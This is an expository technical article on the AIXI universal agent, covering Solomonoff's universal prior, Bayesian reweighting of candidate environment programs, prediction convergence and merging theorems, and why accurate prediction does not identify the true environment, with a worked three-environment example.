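# Unknown Environments in Universal Agents: Learning Which Program Models the World

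## The agent, its candidate programs and the mixture over them

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to collect reward in a world it initially knows almost nothing about. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining two older theories (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). Sequential decision theory gives the best actions for an agent that already has a correct probabilistic model of its world. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction predicts how a sequence will continue when its source is unknown. AIXI would need unlimited computation, so nobody can run it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but add that it has not yet led to practical algorithms that scale.

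The formula that defines AIXI sums over all the computer programs that could be producing what the agent sees, because the agent doesn't know which of them is its world. If it did, the sum would shrink to a single term and only planning would remain. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, remarks that the whole problem is trivial when the environment is deterministic and completely known. Without that knowledge, the agent plans against all the candidates at once, giving shorter programs more weight and adjusting the weights as evidence comes in. It is harder than it seems to determine how much the agent learns about its world from this reweighting.

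### The interaction loop

At each time step t, the agent outputs an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. The sets of actions and percepts are finite, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

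The history h is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy π maps each history to an action or a distribution over actions. An environment ν maps each history and the current action to a distribution over the next percept. The true environment μ is the one that generates the agent's percepts.

Most work on reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, so that the agent can visit the same state many times and average over the visits. AIXI does not assume this. Hutter has in mind an agent that exchanges messages of about 2¹⁶ bits with its environment over a lifetime of about 2³² steps, far fewer than the roughly 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible action–percept pairs. Such an agent may never be in the same situation twice, so it has to learn from one long, unrepeated history.

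There are two ways to write an environment down. One is as a program: a machine that reads the agent's actions from one tape and writes percepts to another, always in the order action, percept, action, percept. Given the same actions, it always writes the same percepts. The other way is as a table of conditional probabilities,

ν(e‖a) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ).

Here e stands for the percepts e₁…eₜ and a for the actions a₁…aₜ. The expression is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e when the agent takes the actions a. Percepts may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

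Each program has a weight, and the probability of e given a is the total weight of the programs that output e on input a. Hutter points out that these weights can mean either that the world is random or that it is deterministic and the agent is unsure which deterministic world it is in, though the mathematics is the same in both cases.

### Weighing programs by their length

Weighing programs requires a common language for them. A universal Turing machine, U, is an idealized computer that can imitate any other computer, given a suitable program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt. A string of one million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it, but a typical run of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. No algorithm computes K, so it can only be approximated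 from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs.

Solomonoff's idea was to feed U with fair coin flips in place of a program and ask how likely the output is to begin with x. The chance that n flips spell out one particular n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ. The answer is therefore

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The sum takes in only minimal programs, those that contain no superfluous bits at the end. This is the universal prior. A program ten bits shorter than its rival gets 1,024 times the weight, which is a numerical form of Ockham's razor. Every program that fits the data also keeps some weight, however long it is, and Leike traces that feature to Epicurus, who advised keeping all explanations consistent with the evidence.

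The length of a program varies between universal machines by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter that translates one machine's language into the other's. This hardly matters for long-run prediction, but a 1,000-bit interpreter can change a program's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and Leike warns that some universal machines are bad choices for AIXI.

A sum over deterministic programs can represent a world with real chance in it by including a separate program for each possible sequence of chance outcomes. Suppose c is a program of ℓ bits that copies every further bit on its input tape to the output. To print a given string x of n bits, the machine reads c followed by x, which is ℓ + n bits in all. That program has weight 2^(−ℓ−n), the product of 2^(−ℓ), a prior weight for the hypothesis "fair coin", and 2^(−n), the probability of x under that hypothesis. The programs for different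 strings all share c, which is all there is to learn about such a world, since the remaining bits are noise.

### Programs that stop

Some programs print a few symbols and then compute for ever without printing another. Their probabilities fall short of 1, which is why the theory needs a looser notion than a probability distribution. A semimeasure is a function ν on strings, with values from 0 to 1, for which

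ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xs), summed over the possible next symbols s.

For a probability distribution, the two sides would be equal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the difference the semimeasure loss at x. One of their examples behaves like a fair coin with probability 1/2 and otherwise produces nothing. It gives the empty string probability 1 and the strings "0" and "1" probability 1/4 each, so the loss at the empty string is 1/2.

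Wyeth and Hutter explain that no algorithm can tell which programs keep producing output and which stop, so any list of all the candidates has to include the defective ones too. The later discussion of decision rules covers what the missing probability should mean to an agent, for instance death or plain ignorance.

### The mixture and Bayes' rule

Collect the candidate environments in a countable hypothesis class and give each a positive prior weight w(ν). The mixture, written with the Greek letter xi, is their weighted average:

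ξ(e‖a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e‖a), summed over every ν in the class.

Aloud: "xi's probability for the percepts e, given the actions a, is the sum over all candidates nu of nu's weight times the probability that nu gives to e when fed a". AIXI uses the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, semimeasures included, with weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this as the most general class "in some arguable sense". Wood and colleagues showed in 2011, as Leike reports, that one can equally define this mixture by summing over programs directly:

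ξ(e‖a) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p for which U(p, a) begins with e.

U(p, a) is what the universal machine prints when it runs p with the actions a on a separate input tape. Leike also assumes that the true environment μ is in the class, which is called the realizable case. Because the class is so large, this assumption is fairly weak, at least for an agent that is not part of the world it models.

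Learning consists of Bayes' rule and nothing else. After history h, with percepts e and actions a, the weight of ν becomes

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(e‖a) / ξ(e‖a).

A candidate gains weight when it gave the observed percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave them a lower one. One wrong prediction permanently eliminates a deterministic program. Deterministic programs that have predicted every percept correctly keep the relative weights the prior gave them, however long the history grows. A stochastic candidate can stay in the mixture at reduced weight after an unlikely percept.

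### Why the agent's own actions are not evidence

The double bar in ν(e‖a) distinguishes actions from ordinary conditions, because an environment assigns probabilities to percepts but not to the agent's actions. The older literature called these environments "conditional" semimeasures. Leike prefers "contextual" because "conditional" wrongly suggests a joint distribution over actions and percepts.

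When policy π interacts with environment ν, the probability of the whole history is π(a‖e) · ν(e‖a), in the notation of *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026). The policy supplies the first factor and the environment supplies the second. In Bayes' rule, π(a‖e) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. This works because the policy depends only on the history, not on any other information about ν.

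*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) reaches the same rule from the theory of causation. The agent sets its own actions, so they are interventions and give it no evidence about the environment. If the agent treated its actions as evidence, and careful agents seldom pressed dangerous buttons under its joint distribution, it could press a button and then infer from the press that the button was safe. When actions are treated as inputs, only what happens after the press can change the weights.

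### Value, discounting and the action rule

An agent that cared only about its next reward would do badly at most things worth doing. Hutter uses chess as the example: if the only reward is a 1 at the end of a won game, then looking one move ahead gives the agent nothing to go on. Adding up all future rewards has the opposite problem, since the sum may be infinite. Discounting is the usual remedy. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, Kim and Lee define the return from step t as

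(1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …).

The factor 1 − γ keeps the return between 0 and 1, and a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of exactly 1. The value V(π, ν | h) is the expected return when policy π acts in environment ν from history h onwards. The optimal value V*(ν | h) is the highest value that any policy can achieve in ν from h.

The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps H for which rewards H or more steps ahead carry at most a share η of the total weight, where η is a chosen tolerance. With a constant discount factor γ, that share is γ^H, so a tolerance of 1% gives a horizon of 44 steps when γ is 0.9 and 459 steps when γ is 0.99. If the reward at step t is instead weighted in proportion to 1/t², the 1% horizon is about 99 times the agent's current age, so it grows as the agent gets older.

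Value in the mixture is an average of values in the candidates, weighted by current belief:

V(π, ξ | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν | h).

The same equation does not hold for the best achievable values. Leike shows that V*(ξ | h) is at most the weighted average of the V*(ν | h), and often strictly less. Each V*(ν | h) is the value of a policy that is optimal for ν, but an agent that does not know ν has to pick one policy for all the candidates. The gap is how much value the agent expects to gain from being told which candidate is true.

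AIXI is the policy that achieves V*(ξ | h). Spelled out, with m for the last step it plans for, its action at step t is

aₜ = argmax over aₜ of Σ over eₜ of (γₜrₜξₜ + max over aₜ₊₁ of Σ over eₜ₊₁ of (γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ξₜ₊₁ + … + max over aₘ of Σ over eₘ of γₘrₘξₘ)…),

where γₖ is the discount weight of step k and ξₖ is the mixture's probability ξ(e₁…eₖ‖a₁…aₖ), that is, the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs that answer the first k actions with the first k percepts.

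The first operator, "argmax over aₜ", picks the action that makes the rest of the expression largest. "Σ over eₜ" sums over every possible percept, and each later "max" picks the best next action given the percepts received by then. The alternation matters because the agent sees eₜ before it chooses aₜ₊₁, so a plan can use what the agent expects to learn. Each reward is added at the step where it arrives, outside the sums over later percepts, and counts in proportion to its discount weight and to the mixture's probability of the percepts up to and including that step. For an infinite future, m grows without limit.

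Every ξₖ includes the actual past, so only programs that reproduce that past contribute. This has the same effect as updating the weights by Bayes' rule and planning with the updated weights, so the formula needs no separate learning step.

Hutter's original version multiplies the entire sum of rewards by the probability of the complete percept sequence up to step m. This is equivalent to the corrected form for ordinary probability distributions but not for semimeasures, because it leaves out rewards collected before a program stops producing output. Leike shows that the older form does not correctly maximize expected reward, and considers the fix a minor technical one.

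By construction, no policy has a higher expected return than AIXI when the average is taken over all candidates, weighted by their priors. The agent acts in only one environment, however, and Genewein and colleagues stress that being optimal on average does not make AIXI the best agent in each one.

### A class of three environments

This example uses a class of candidate programs small enough to work through by hand, which makes the later results easier to check. The agent has two actions, L and R, and its percept is just the reward.

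| Environment | Prior weight | Action L | Action R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν₁ | 0.3 | reward 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | reward 1 every time |
| ν₂ | 0.5 | reward 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | the first R brings reward 0 for ever, whatever the agent does next |
| ν₃ | 0.2 | reward 1 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 | the first R brings reward 0 for ever, whatever the agent does next |

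The true environment is ν₁ unless the text says otherwise. The prior weights are stipulated here, not derived from program length. Each of the three candidates is a proper probability distribution, so its probabilities sum to 1. ν₁ and ν₂ differ only in what R does, and ν₂ and ν₃ differ only in what L does.

### Three questions about learning

"Does the agent learn its environment?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

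The mixture's predictions converge if its probabilities for upcoming percepts approach those of μ along the agent's actual history. Solomonoff proved a result of this kind in 1978 for sequences that the predictor observes but does not influence.

The agent identifies the program μ only if the weight w(μ | h) approaches 1, but the weight of a rival that makes the same predictions as μ about everything that happens never falls relative to μ's.

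We can judge whether the agent acts well by comparing V(π, μ | h), the true value of its policy, with V*(μ | h), the best value still available. In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter conjectures universal optimality, partly by analogy with pure prediction, but had no proof of it.

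## How the mixture's predictions converge to the true environment

Prediction has the strongest guarantees of any part of learning. If the true environment μ has positive prior weight, the mixture's expected total prediction error is finite even over an infinite future, and a few lines of algebra give an upper bound on it.

For a fixed sequence of actions, each candidate is an ordinary probability distribution over sequences of percepts, which is the setting Solomonoff studied. Hutter notes that the convergence proof also works for environments with actions. The agent can still choose its actions as it goes, because its policy's factor π(a‖e) cancels from the ratio of μ to ξ, just as it did from Bayes' rule. We can leave the actions implicit and write μ(e) and ξ(e) for μ(e‖a) and ξ(e‖a).

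### From dominance to a finite total of errors

The mixture is a sum of terms w(ν) · ν(e), none of them negative. Dropping every term except the one for μ can only make the sum smaller:

ξ(e) ≥ w(μ) · μ(e), for every finite percept sequence e.

This property is called dominance. In the three-environment example, w(ν₁) is 0.3, so the mixture gives every history at least 30% of the probability that ν₁ gives it. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* derives nearly all of the prediction results from this inequality and hardly uses the rule for updating weights.

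Rearranged, the inequality puts the ratio μ(e)/ξ(e) at 1/w(μ) or less. Take the natural logarithm and average over all percept sequences of length n, weighted by their true probabilities:

Dₙ = Σ μ(e) · ln(μ(e)/ξ(e)) ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

Dₙ is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between μ and ξ over n steps. It measures how much more probability μ gives the actual percepts than ξ does, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The bound on the right does not depend on n, so it holds at every horizon.

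The next step is to get from whole histories to single predictions, and *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* does this with the chain rule. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its successive percepts. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and Dₙ becomes the expected total of the one-step relative entropies d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ. Now let sₜ be the squared prediction error at step t, that is, the sum of (μ(eₜ | h) − ξ(eₜ | h))² over all possible percepts eₜ. A standard inequality puts sₜ at or below dₜ, and so

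expected value of (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ≤ Dₙ ≤ ln(1/w(μ)), for every n.

A sum of infinitely many non-negative squared errors can be finite only if the errors tend to 0, so the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones with μ-probability 1. This result is Solomonoff's convergence theorem. Under the universal prior, w(μ) is about 2^(−K(μ)), so the bound on the expected total squared error is about K(μ) ln 2, or 0.69 for each bit of the shortest program for μ. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 693. The argument doesn't require the mixture's probabilities to sum to 1, so it also works when some of the candidates are semimeasures, provided μ itself is a proper distribution.

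Besides implying convergence, the finite total limits the expected number of large errors. Every step at which the mixture's probability for some percept is off by more than ε adds at least ε² to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most ln(1/w(μ))/ε². Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, also bound the probability of many large errors. They measure the error at each step by the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the true and predicted probabilities. The probability that this error reaches ε on at least (ln(1/w(μ)) + c)/ε steps is at most e^(−c/2), which is below 1% for c = 10.

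These limits restrict how many errors the mixture makes but not when it makes them. If μ behaves exactly like some simpler environment for a million steps and then starts to behave differently, the mixture will make many of its errors after step one million.

They also require positive weight on μ. In a continuous family, such as all coins with any bias between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives each single bias zero weight. Hutter shows that for well-behaved families of this kind, the relative entropy keeps growing, but only logarithmically in n. It grows because the mixture has to estimate the bias to an accuracy of about 1/√n.

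Solomonoff's theorem is about differences between probabilities. Péter Gács later proved that the ratio ξ/μ also tends to 1 for the percepts that occur. For other percepts, the ratio can grow without bound. In an example from Hutter and Muchnik, the environment outputs 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³), and 0 otherwise. With probability 0.45 it never outputs a 1. Along that history of zeros, the universal mixture's probability for a 1 at step n shrinks no faster than 1/n², up to a constant factor. Both probabilities tend to 0, so their difference does too, but the mixture's probability is too high by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n.

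### The elimination of ν₃

Let the agent in the three-environment example take L at every step, with ν₁ as the true environment. At the start, the mixture's probability of a reward of 1 (a win, for short) is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56,

and the true probability is 0.6. The squared error is 0.04² for a win plus 0.04² for a loss, 0.0032 in all. The one-step relative entropy is 0.00327, just above it, as the inequality requires.

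A win multiplies the likelihood ratio of ν₃ to ν₁ by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, and a loss multiplies it by 3/2. After 60 wins and 40 losses, which is the average record under ν₁, the 40 losses cancel 40 of the wins. The ratio is then (2/3)²⁰, about 0.0003. Since ν₁ and ν₂ give this history the same probability, the posterior weight of ν₃ is

0.2 × 0.0003 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.0003) ≈ 0.000075.

The mixture's probability of a win is now 0.599985. The evidence has all but eliminated ν₃, although its weight never reaches exactly 0.

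The general theorem limits the total relative entropy to ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, but the actual total is far smaller. As long as the agent takes only L, ν₁ and ν₂ make identical predictions and behave like one candidate with weight 0.8. This lowers the limit to ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, and the total converges to this limit. On average, the predicted win probability is off by more than 0.05 on at most 45 steps in the agent's whole life. The agent still never learns whether ν₁ or ν₂ is true, because their identical predictions keep their weights in the ratio 3 to 5.

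### Counting wrong guesses

For deterministic environments, an even simpler argument is based on counting mistakes. Suppose that at every step a predictor names the percept with the highest probability under the mixture.

1. If the named percept is wrong, the percept that did occur had a probability of at most 1/2. The named one had at least as much, and together they cannot exceed 1.
2. Each error therefore cuts the mixture's probability for the history to half or less of what it was. Correct predictions can't raise it again, because the probability of a longer history is never greater than that of its beginning. After m errors, ξ(e) is at most 2^(−m).
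3. The true environment gives its own percepts probability 1, so by dominance ξ(e) never falls below w(μ).
4. Hence 2^(−m) ≥ w(μ), and m is at most log₂(1/w(μ)).

If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, that program has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the predictor makes at most about 1,000 errors, however long the sequence runs. Hutter proves that no better limit holds in general. Suppose the class contains every sequence that starts with an arbitrary block of k bits and continues with zeros, and each of these 2^k sequences has the same weight. Any predictor will be wrong at each of the first k steps on one of them.

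The length of any program that prints the sequence gives a valid limit, but Leike points out that no algorithm can find the tightest limit because K is not computable.

Leike also describes, for any predictor, a sequence that defeats it. Each bit of the sequence is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. If the predictor is computable, the sequence is too, because an algorithm can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. So no computable predictor can make only finitely many errors on every computable sequence.

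When μ involves chance, even a predictor that knows μ keeps making errors, so we measure the mixture by how many more it makes. Let E be the informed predictor's expected number of errors over n steps, and let S be the expected total squared error. Hutter proves that the mixture makes at most 2S + 2√(E · S) additional errors on average. In the example, the informed predictor always predicts a win and is wrong 40% of the time, so E is 4,000 over 10,000 steps. Since S is at most 0.22, the mixture makes at most about 60 more errors on average.

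Even that figure can be lowered, because the square-root term matters only for sources close to a fair coin. Leike shows that if every percept is a win or a loss and the true probability of a win always differs from 1/2 by at least ε, the expected number of additional errors is at most Dₙ/ε. Here ε is 0.1, so the mixture makes at most 2.2 additional errors on average over the whole future.

However, counting errors is a cruder test than comparing probabilities. Leike gives the example of a coin that lands heads a third of the time and a predictor that always puts the chance of heads at a quarter. The predictor guesses tails at every toss, as would one given the true probability, so it makes no additional errors even though it never learns that probability.

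Hutter extends the error theorem to any bounded loss. For example, the loss from choosing an umbrella or sunglasses depends on both the choice and the weather. The mixture's additional loss has a bound of the same form, with Dₙ in place of S. This result assumes that the choice does not affect what happens next. The assumption holds for the umbrella, which does not change tomorrow's weather, but most agents violate it. In ν₂, for instance, the first R determines every later reward.

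### Merging: agreement about the whole future

The results so far concern the next percept, but a planning agent also needs probabilities for events many steps ahead. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the convergence extends to the entire infinite future. Their condition is absolute continuity: every event that has probability 0 under ξ also has probability 0 under μ. An event here is any statement about the whole sequence of percepts, including statements that no finite history can settle. If the condition holds, then with μ-probability 1

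the largest difference |μ(A | h) − ξ(A | h)| over all events A

tends to 0 as the history h grows. This is strong merging.

Dominance implies absolute continuity. If ξ(A) = 0, then w(μ) · μ(A) = 0, and since w(μ) is positive, μ(A) = 0. Every mixture that contains μ therefore merges strongly with it, and the universal mixture merges strongly with every computable environment. Leike applies this to the puzzle of how finitely many observations can support the claim that all ravens are black. Let A be the event that every raven ever observed is black. If μ(A) = 1, the mixture's probability for A also tends to 1, although no finite number of ravens proves the claim.

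Strong merging also partly answers the complaint that the choice of prior is arbitrary. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, describe how agents who start from different but sufficiently compatible priors reach agreement as data come in. They add that compatibility is a substantive requirement, because the priors have to share some basic assumptions about the process that produces the data.

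Weaker conditions give weaker kinds of merging. They can be ordered using only the ratio Yₜ = ξ(e)/μ(e), where e is the first t percepts of a sequence that μ generates. Leike collects the results, many of them from work by Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky on learning in games.

| Condition | Behaviour of Yₜ | Resulting agreement between ξ and μ |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | stays above a fixed positive constant on every history | strong merging: about all events, however distant |
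| Absolute continuity | with probability 1, does not tend to 0 | strong merging |
| Vanishing steps | with probability 1, Yₜ₊₁/Yₜ tends to 1 | weak merging: about any fixed number of coming percepts |
| Weak dominance | with probability 1, shrinks more slowly than any exponential | almost weak merging: as in weak merging, except on a vanishing fraction of steps |

Absolute continuity is a slightly weaker condition than dominance. For example, suppose a source outputs 1 with probability 2/3 until its first 0 and then behaves like a fair coin, while the predictor treats the sequence as fair coin flips from the start. If the history is all ones, Yₜ is (3/4)^t, which tends to 0, so dominance fails. But with probability 1 the source eventually outputs a 0, after which Yₜ stays constant and the predictions agree.

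The gap between strong and weak merging is wider. A predictor that estimates the chance of heads from the frequency so far merges weakly with every coin of fixed but unknown bias, because its next-toss predictions converge to the true probability by the law of large numbers. No predictor can merge strongly with every such coin. Each bias r has a matching event, that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly r. These events are mutually exclusive, so a predictor can give positive probability to at most countably many of them, but there are uncountably many biases. For every coin whose event gets probability 0, the predictor's probability stays at 0 however many tosses are observed, while the true probability is 1.

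For the last case, suppose the true sequence is all ones, and the predictor gives the next 1 a probability of 1/2 at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a probability of 1 at every other step. Yₜ halves only at these steps, so it decays much more slowly than exponentially. The fraction of steps on which the predictor is wrong therefore goes to zero, but it never stops making large errors.

Almost weak merging is useful because some computable predictors achieve it. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, divides each program's weight by its running time. Leike reports that a variant of it weakly dominates every source whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time. The guarantee for a computable prior covers fewer sources than the guarantee for an incomputable one, and it allows occasional inaccurate predictions.

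*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that Blackwell and Dubins's condition, absolute continuity, is essentially necessary as well as sufficient for strong merging, at least for a predictor that gives every finite history positive probability. The coin example follows the same logic, because if the predictor gives an event probability 0, no amount of evidence can raise it.

The theorem's meaning also depends on what μ represents. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) discusses the Bayesian reading, in which μ is one forecaster's opinion and the result is only that this forecaster expects the other to come to agree. If μ is the process that generates the percepts, the result is a fact about the world. The theory of universal agents uses this second reading, so it assumes that some candidate in the class is the true environment.

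### Constants, slow steps and exceptional sequences

The choice of universal machine hardly matters in the long run, but it changes the number of errors that the theorem permits. If an interpreter between two machines takes 1,000 bits, the theorem may permit 1,050 errors on one machine for a sequence that has a 50-bit program on the other. Leike concludes that every finite-time guarantee depends on the machine. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists identifying "natural" universal machines as the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

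Any real predictor can only approximate the mixture, which makes low prior weights more costly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor ρ whose relative entropy from ξ is at most η. They have large language models in mind, since training that minimizes prediction loss over many tasks approximates a Bayesian mixture. In environment μ, the total squared error of ρ is at most of the order of

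log₂(1/w(μ)) + η/w(μ).

For an environment of weight 2⁻²⁰ and an approximation gap η of 0.001 bits, the first term is 20 and the second is about 1,050.

Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case by constructing a predictor ρ that incurs it. They choose an opening sequence that has a tiny probability q under the mixture but is certain under μ. ρ copies the mixture everywhere except for the η/q steps after this opening, where it assigns equal probability to 0 and 1. Because the opening is so unlikely under the mixture, the change adds at most η to the relative entropy. In μ the opening always occurs, and each of these uniform predictions adds 1/2 to the squared error. When Li and Teng average over environments according to the prior, the additional error is only of order η. An approximate predictor can thus be excellent on typical tasks and poor on rare ones. This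 problem does not appear in the classical theorem, where a low prior weight raises the error bound only logarithmically.

Even the exact mixture converges unevenly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes convergence as rapid for deterministic sequences, with the probability given to a wrong symbol below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps t. The exceptions are steps whose number has a short description. Suppose the true sequence is all ones. For every t, a program of length K(t) plus a constant prints t − 1 ones and then a 0, so the mixture gives a 0 at step t a probability of at least about 2^(−K(t)). This bound is minute for a typical t near a million but larger at t = 2²⁰, because "2 to the power 20" takes few bits to specify.

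As a result, no computable rate of convergence holds at every step. Take any computable function f(t) that tends to 0, and let tₖ be the first step at which it falls below 2^(−k). Given f, we can compute tₖ from k, so K(tₖ) is at most about 2 log₂ k plus a constant. The mixture's error at step tₖ is therefore at least on the order of 1/k², which is far above f(tₖ) for large k. Hutter conjectured that the effect is real and not a by-product of programs that stop printing, but had no proof for the version of the mixture that rescales its probabilities to sum to 1. The total is still finite, so these errors must become rarer or smaller.

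The last limitation is that the theorem guarantees convergence only with probability 1. In the three-environment example, suppose wins and losses alternate forever. The likelihood ratio of ν₃ to ν₁ then switches between 2/3 and 1, the posterior weight of ν₃ switches between 0.14 and 0.20, and the predicted probability of a win never settles at 0.6. This does not contradict the theorem, because ν₁ gives the alternating sequence probability 0. The sequence is also obviously non-random, and one might hope that convergence fails only on such sequences.

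Martin-Löf randomness makes this hope precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every effective statistical test, such as a check that its long-run frequencies are right. Equivalently, the universal mixture never gives a beginning of the sequence more than a fixed multiple of the probability that μ gives it. Almost all sequences that μ generates are Martin-Löf random, and earlier authors had published proofs that the universal mixture converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

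Hutter and Muchnik showed that those proofs were mistaken. They constructed a random sequence of fair coin flips, roughly the first in alphabetical order, and a special semimeasure. They then averaged an arbitrary universal mixture M with this semimeasure to form a second universal mixture. On the constructed sequence, at least one of the two mixtures misses the true probability by more than a fixed amount on a non-vanishing fraction of steps. They also built a predictor that converges on every random sequence, but it is not universal. It was still unknown when they wrote whether some universal mixture also converges on every random sequence.

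Computable predictors behave better in this respect. Huttegger and colleagues consider all computable predictors whose total relative entropy from μ is finite. They prove that a sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ exactly when, for each of these predictors, the one-step relative entropies along that sequence have a finite sum. The theorem does not cover the universal mixture, which is not computable, and nobody has identified the exact set of sequences on which Solomonoff's convergence holds. This gap matters little in practice for an agent, because the set of exceptional sequences has probability 0 in its environment. The choice of machine matters more, because it can affect everything the agent predicts within a realistic lifetime.

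## Why good prediction does not identify the true program

The convergence theorems compare the mixture's predictions with those of μ but do not determine how much weight μ ends up with. The mixture can predict perfectly forever while most of its weight is on other candidates. This can happen even when the agent only observes, so this section also leaves actions implicit.

### Where the weight of μ settles

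By Bayes' rule, the weight of μ after the percepts e is w(μ) · μ(e)/ξ(e). The inverse ratio, ξ(e)/μ(e), is easier to follow. If μ generates the next percept s, the expected value of this ratio one step later is

Σ μ(s | e) · ξ(es)/μ(es) = Σ ξ(es)/μ(e) ≤ ξ(e)/μ(e), summed over the percepts s that μ allows.

So the ratio never grows on average. If the two sides are equal at every step, the ratio is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Leike uses a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1953, which states that a nonnegative quantity that never grows on average converges to a finite limit with probability 1. Dominance keeps ξ(e)/μ(e) at or above w(μ). The weight of μ therefore converges, with μ-probability 1, to a limit greater than 0 and at most 1.

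The weight can fall, but it rarely falls far. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever drops to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%.

To see how the limit can stay below 1, take P, the source from the last section that outputs 1 with probability 2/3 until its first 0 and then tosses a fair coin. Let P be the true environment, let its only rival be a fair coin throughout, and give each a prior weight of 0.5. Suppose the first symbol is 0. P gave this symbol a probability of 1/3 and the rival gave it 1/2, so the posterior weight of P is

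(0.5 × 1/3) / (0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/2) = 0.4,

and the rival has 0.6. From now on both candidates are fair coins. Every further symbol halves both probabilities, so the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6 for ever. The mixture made one inaccurate prediction, a probability of 7/12 for a 1 at the first step instead of 2/3, and all its later predictions are exactly right.

A longer run of ones before the first 0 is better evidence for P:

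| Ones before the first 0 | Probability under P | Final weight of P | Final weight of the fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

With probability 5/9, the true source ends with less weight than it started with. Its average final weight is 0.53, only slightly above its prior weight.

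### Which rivals the evidence eliminates

The argument for ξ(e)/μ(e) also works for ν(e)/μ(e), where ν is any rival. With μ-probability 1 this ratio has a finite limit, g(ν), and the weight of μ tends to

w(μ) / (w(μ) + Σ w(ν) · g(ν)), summed over the rivals ν.

In the example, g is 3/2 when the first symbol is 0, so the formula gives a limit of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4. The limit is 1 only if g(ν) is 0 for every rival.

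*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) relates g(ν) to a standard classification of probability distributions. Two distributions are mutually singular if some event has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. Any ν splits uniquely into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to μ and a part that is singular to μ, and g(ν) is the density of the absolutely continuous part. The ratio therefore tends to 0 with μ-probability 1 exactly when ν has no absolutely continuous part, which means that ν and μ are mutually singular.

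Coins with different biases are mutually singular because their long-run frequencies of heads differ. This is why ν₃ lost its weight in the three-environment example. Its log-likelihood ratio to ν₁ falls by 0.08 nats per step on average, without limit.

Much smaller differences are enough to eliminate a rival if they fade slowly. Suppose μ is a fair coin, and a rival gives heads a slightly higher probability at each toss t. By Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 theorem, the rival's weight tends to 0 exactly when the squares of its deviations from 1/2 add up to infinity. If the deviation is 1/(4√t), the squares, 1/(16t), have an infinite sum, so the rival's weight tends to 0. If the deviation is 1/(4t), the squares add up to only about 0.10, and the rival keeps some weight for ever. Both rivals' predictions for the next toss converge to 1/2, so a candidate can lose all its weight even though its one-step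 predictions become accurate.

Hutter proves that on almost every sequence from the true program μ, either ν(e)/μ(e) tends to 0 for a candidate ν, or ν merges strongly with μ. The mixture can predict so well without identifying μ because, in the long run, it averages over candidates that all make the same predictions.

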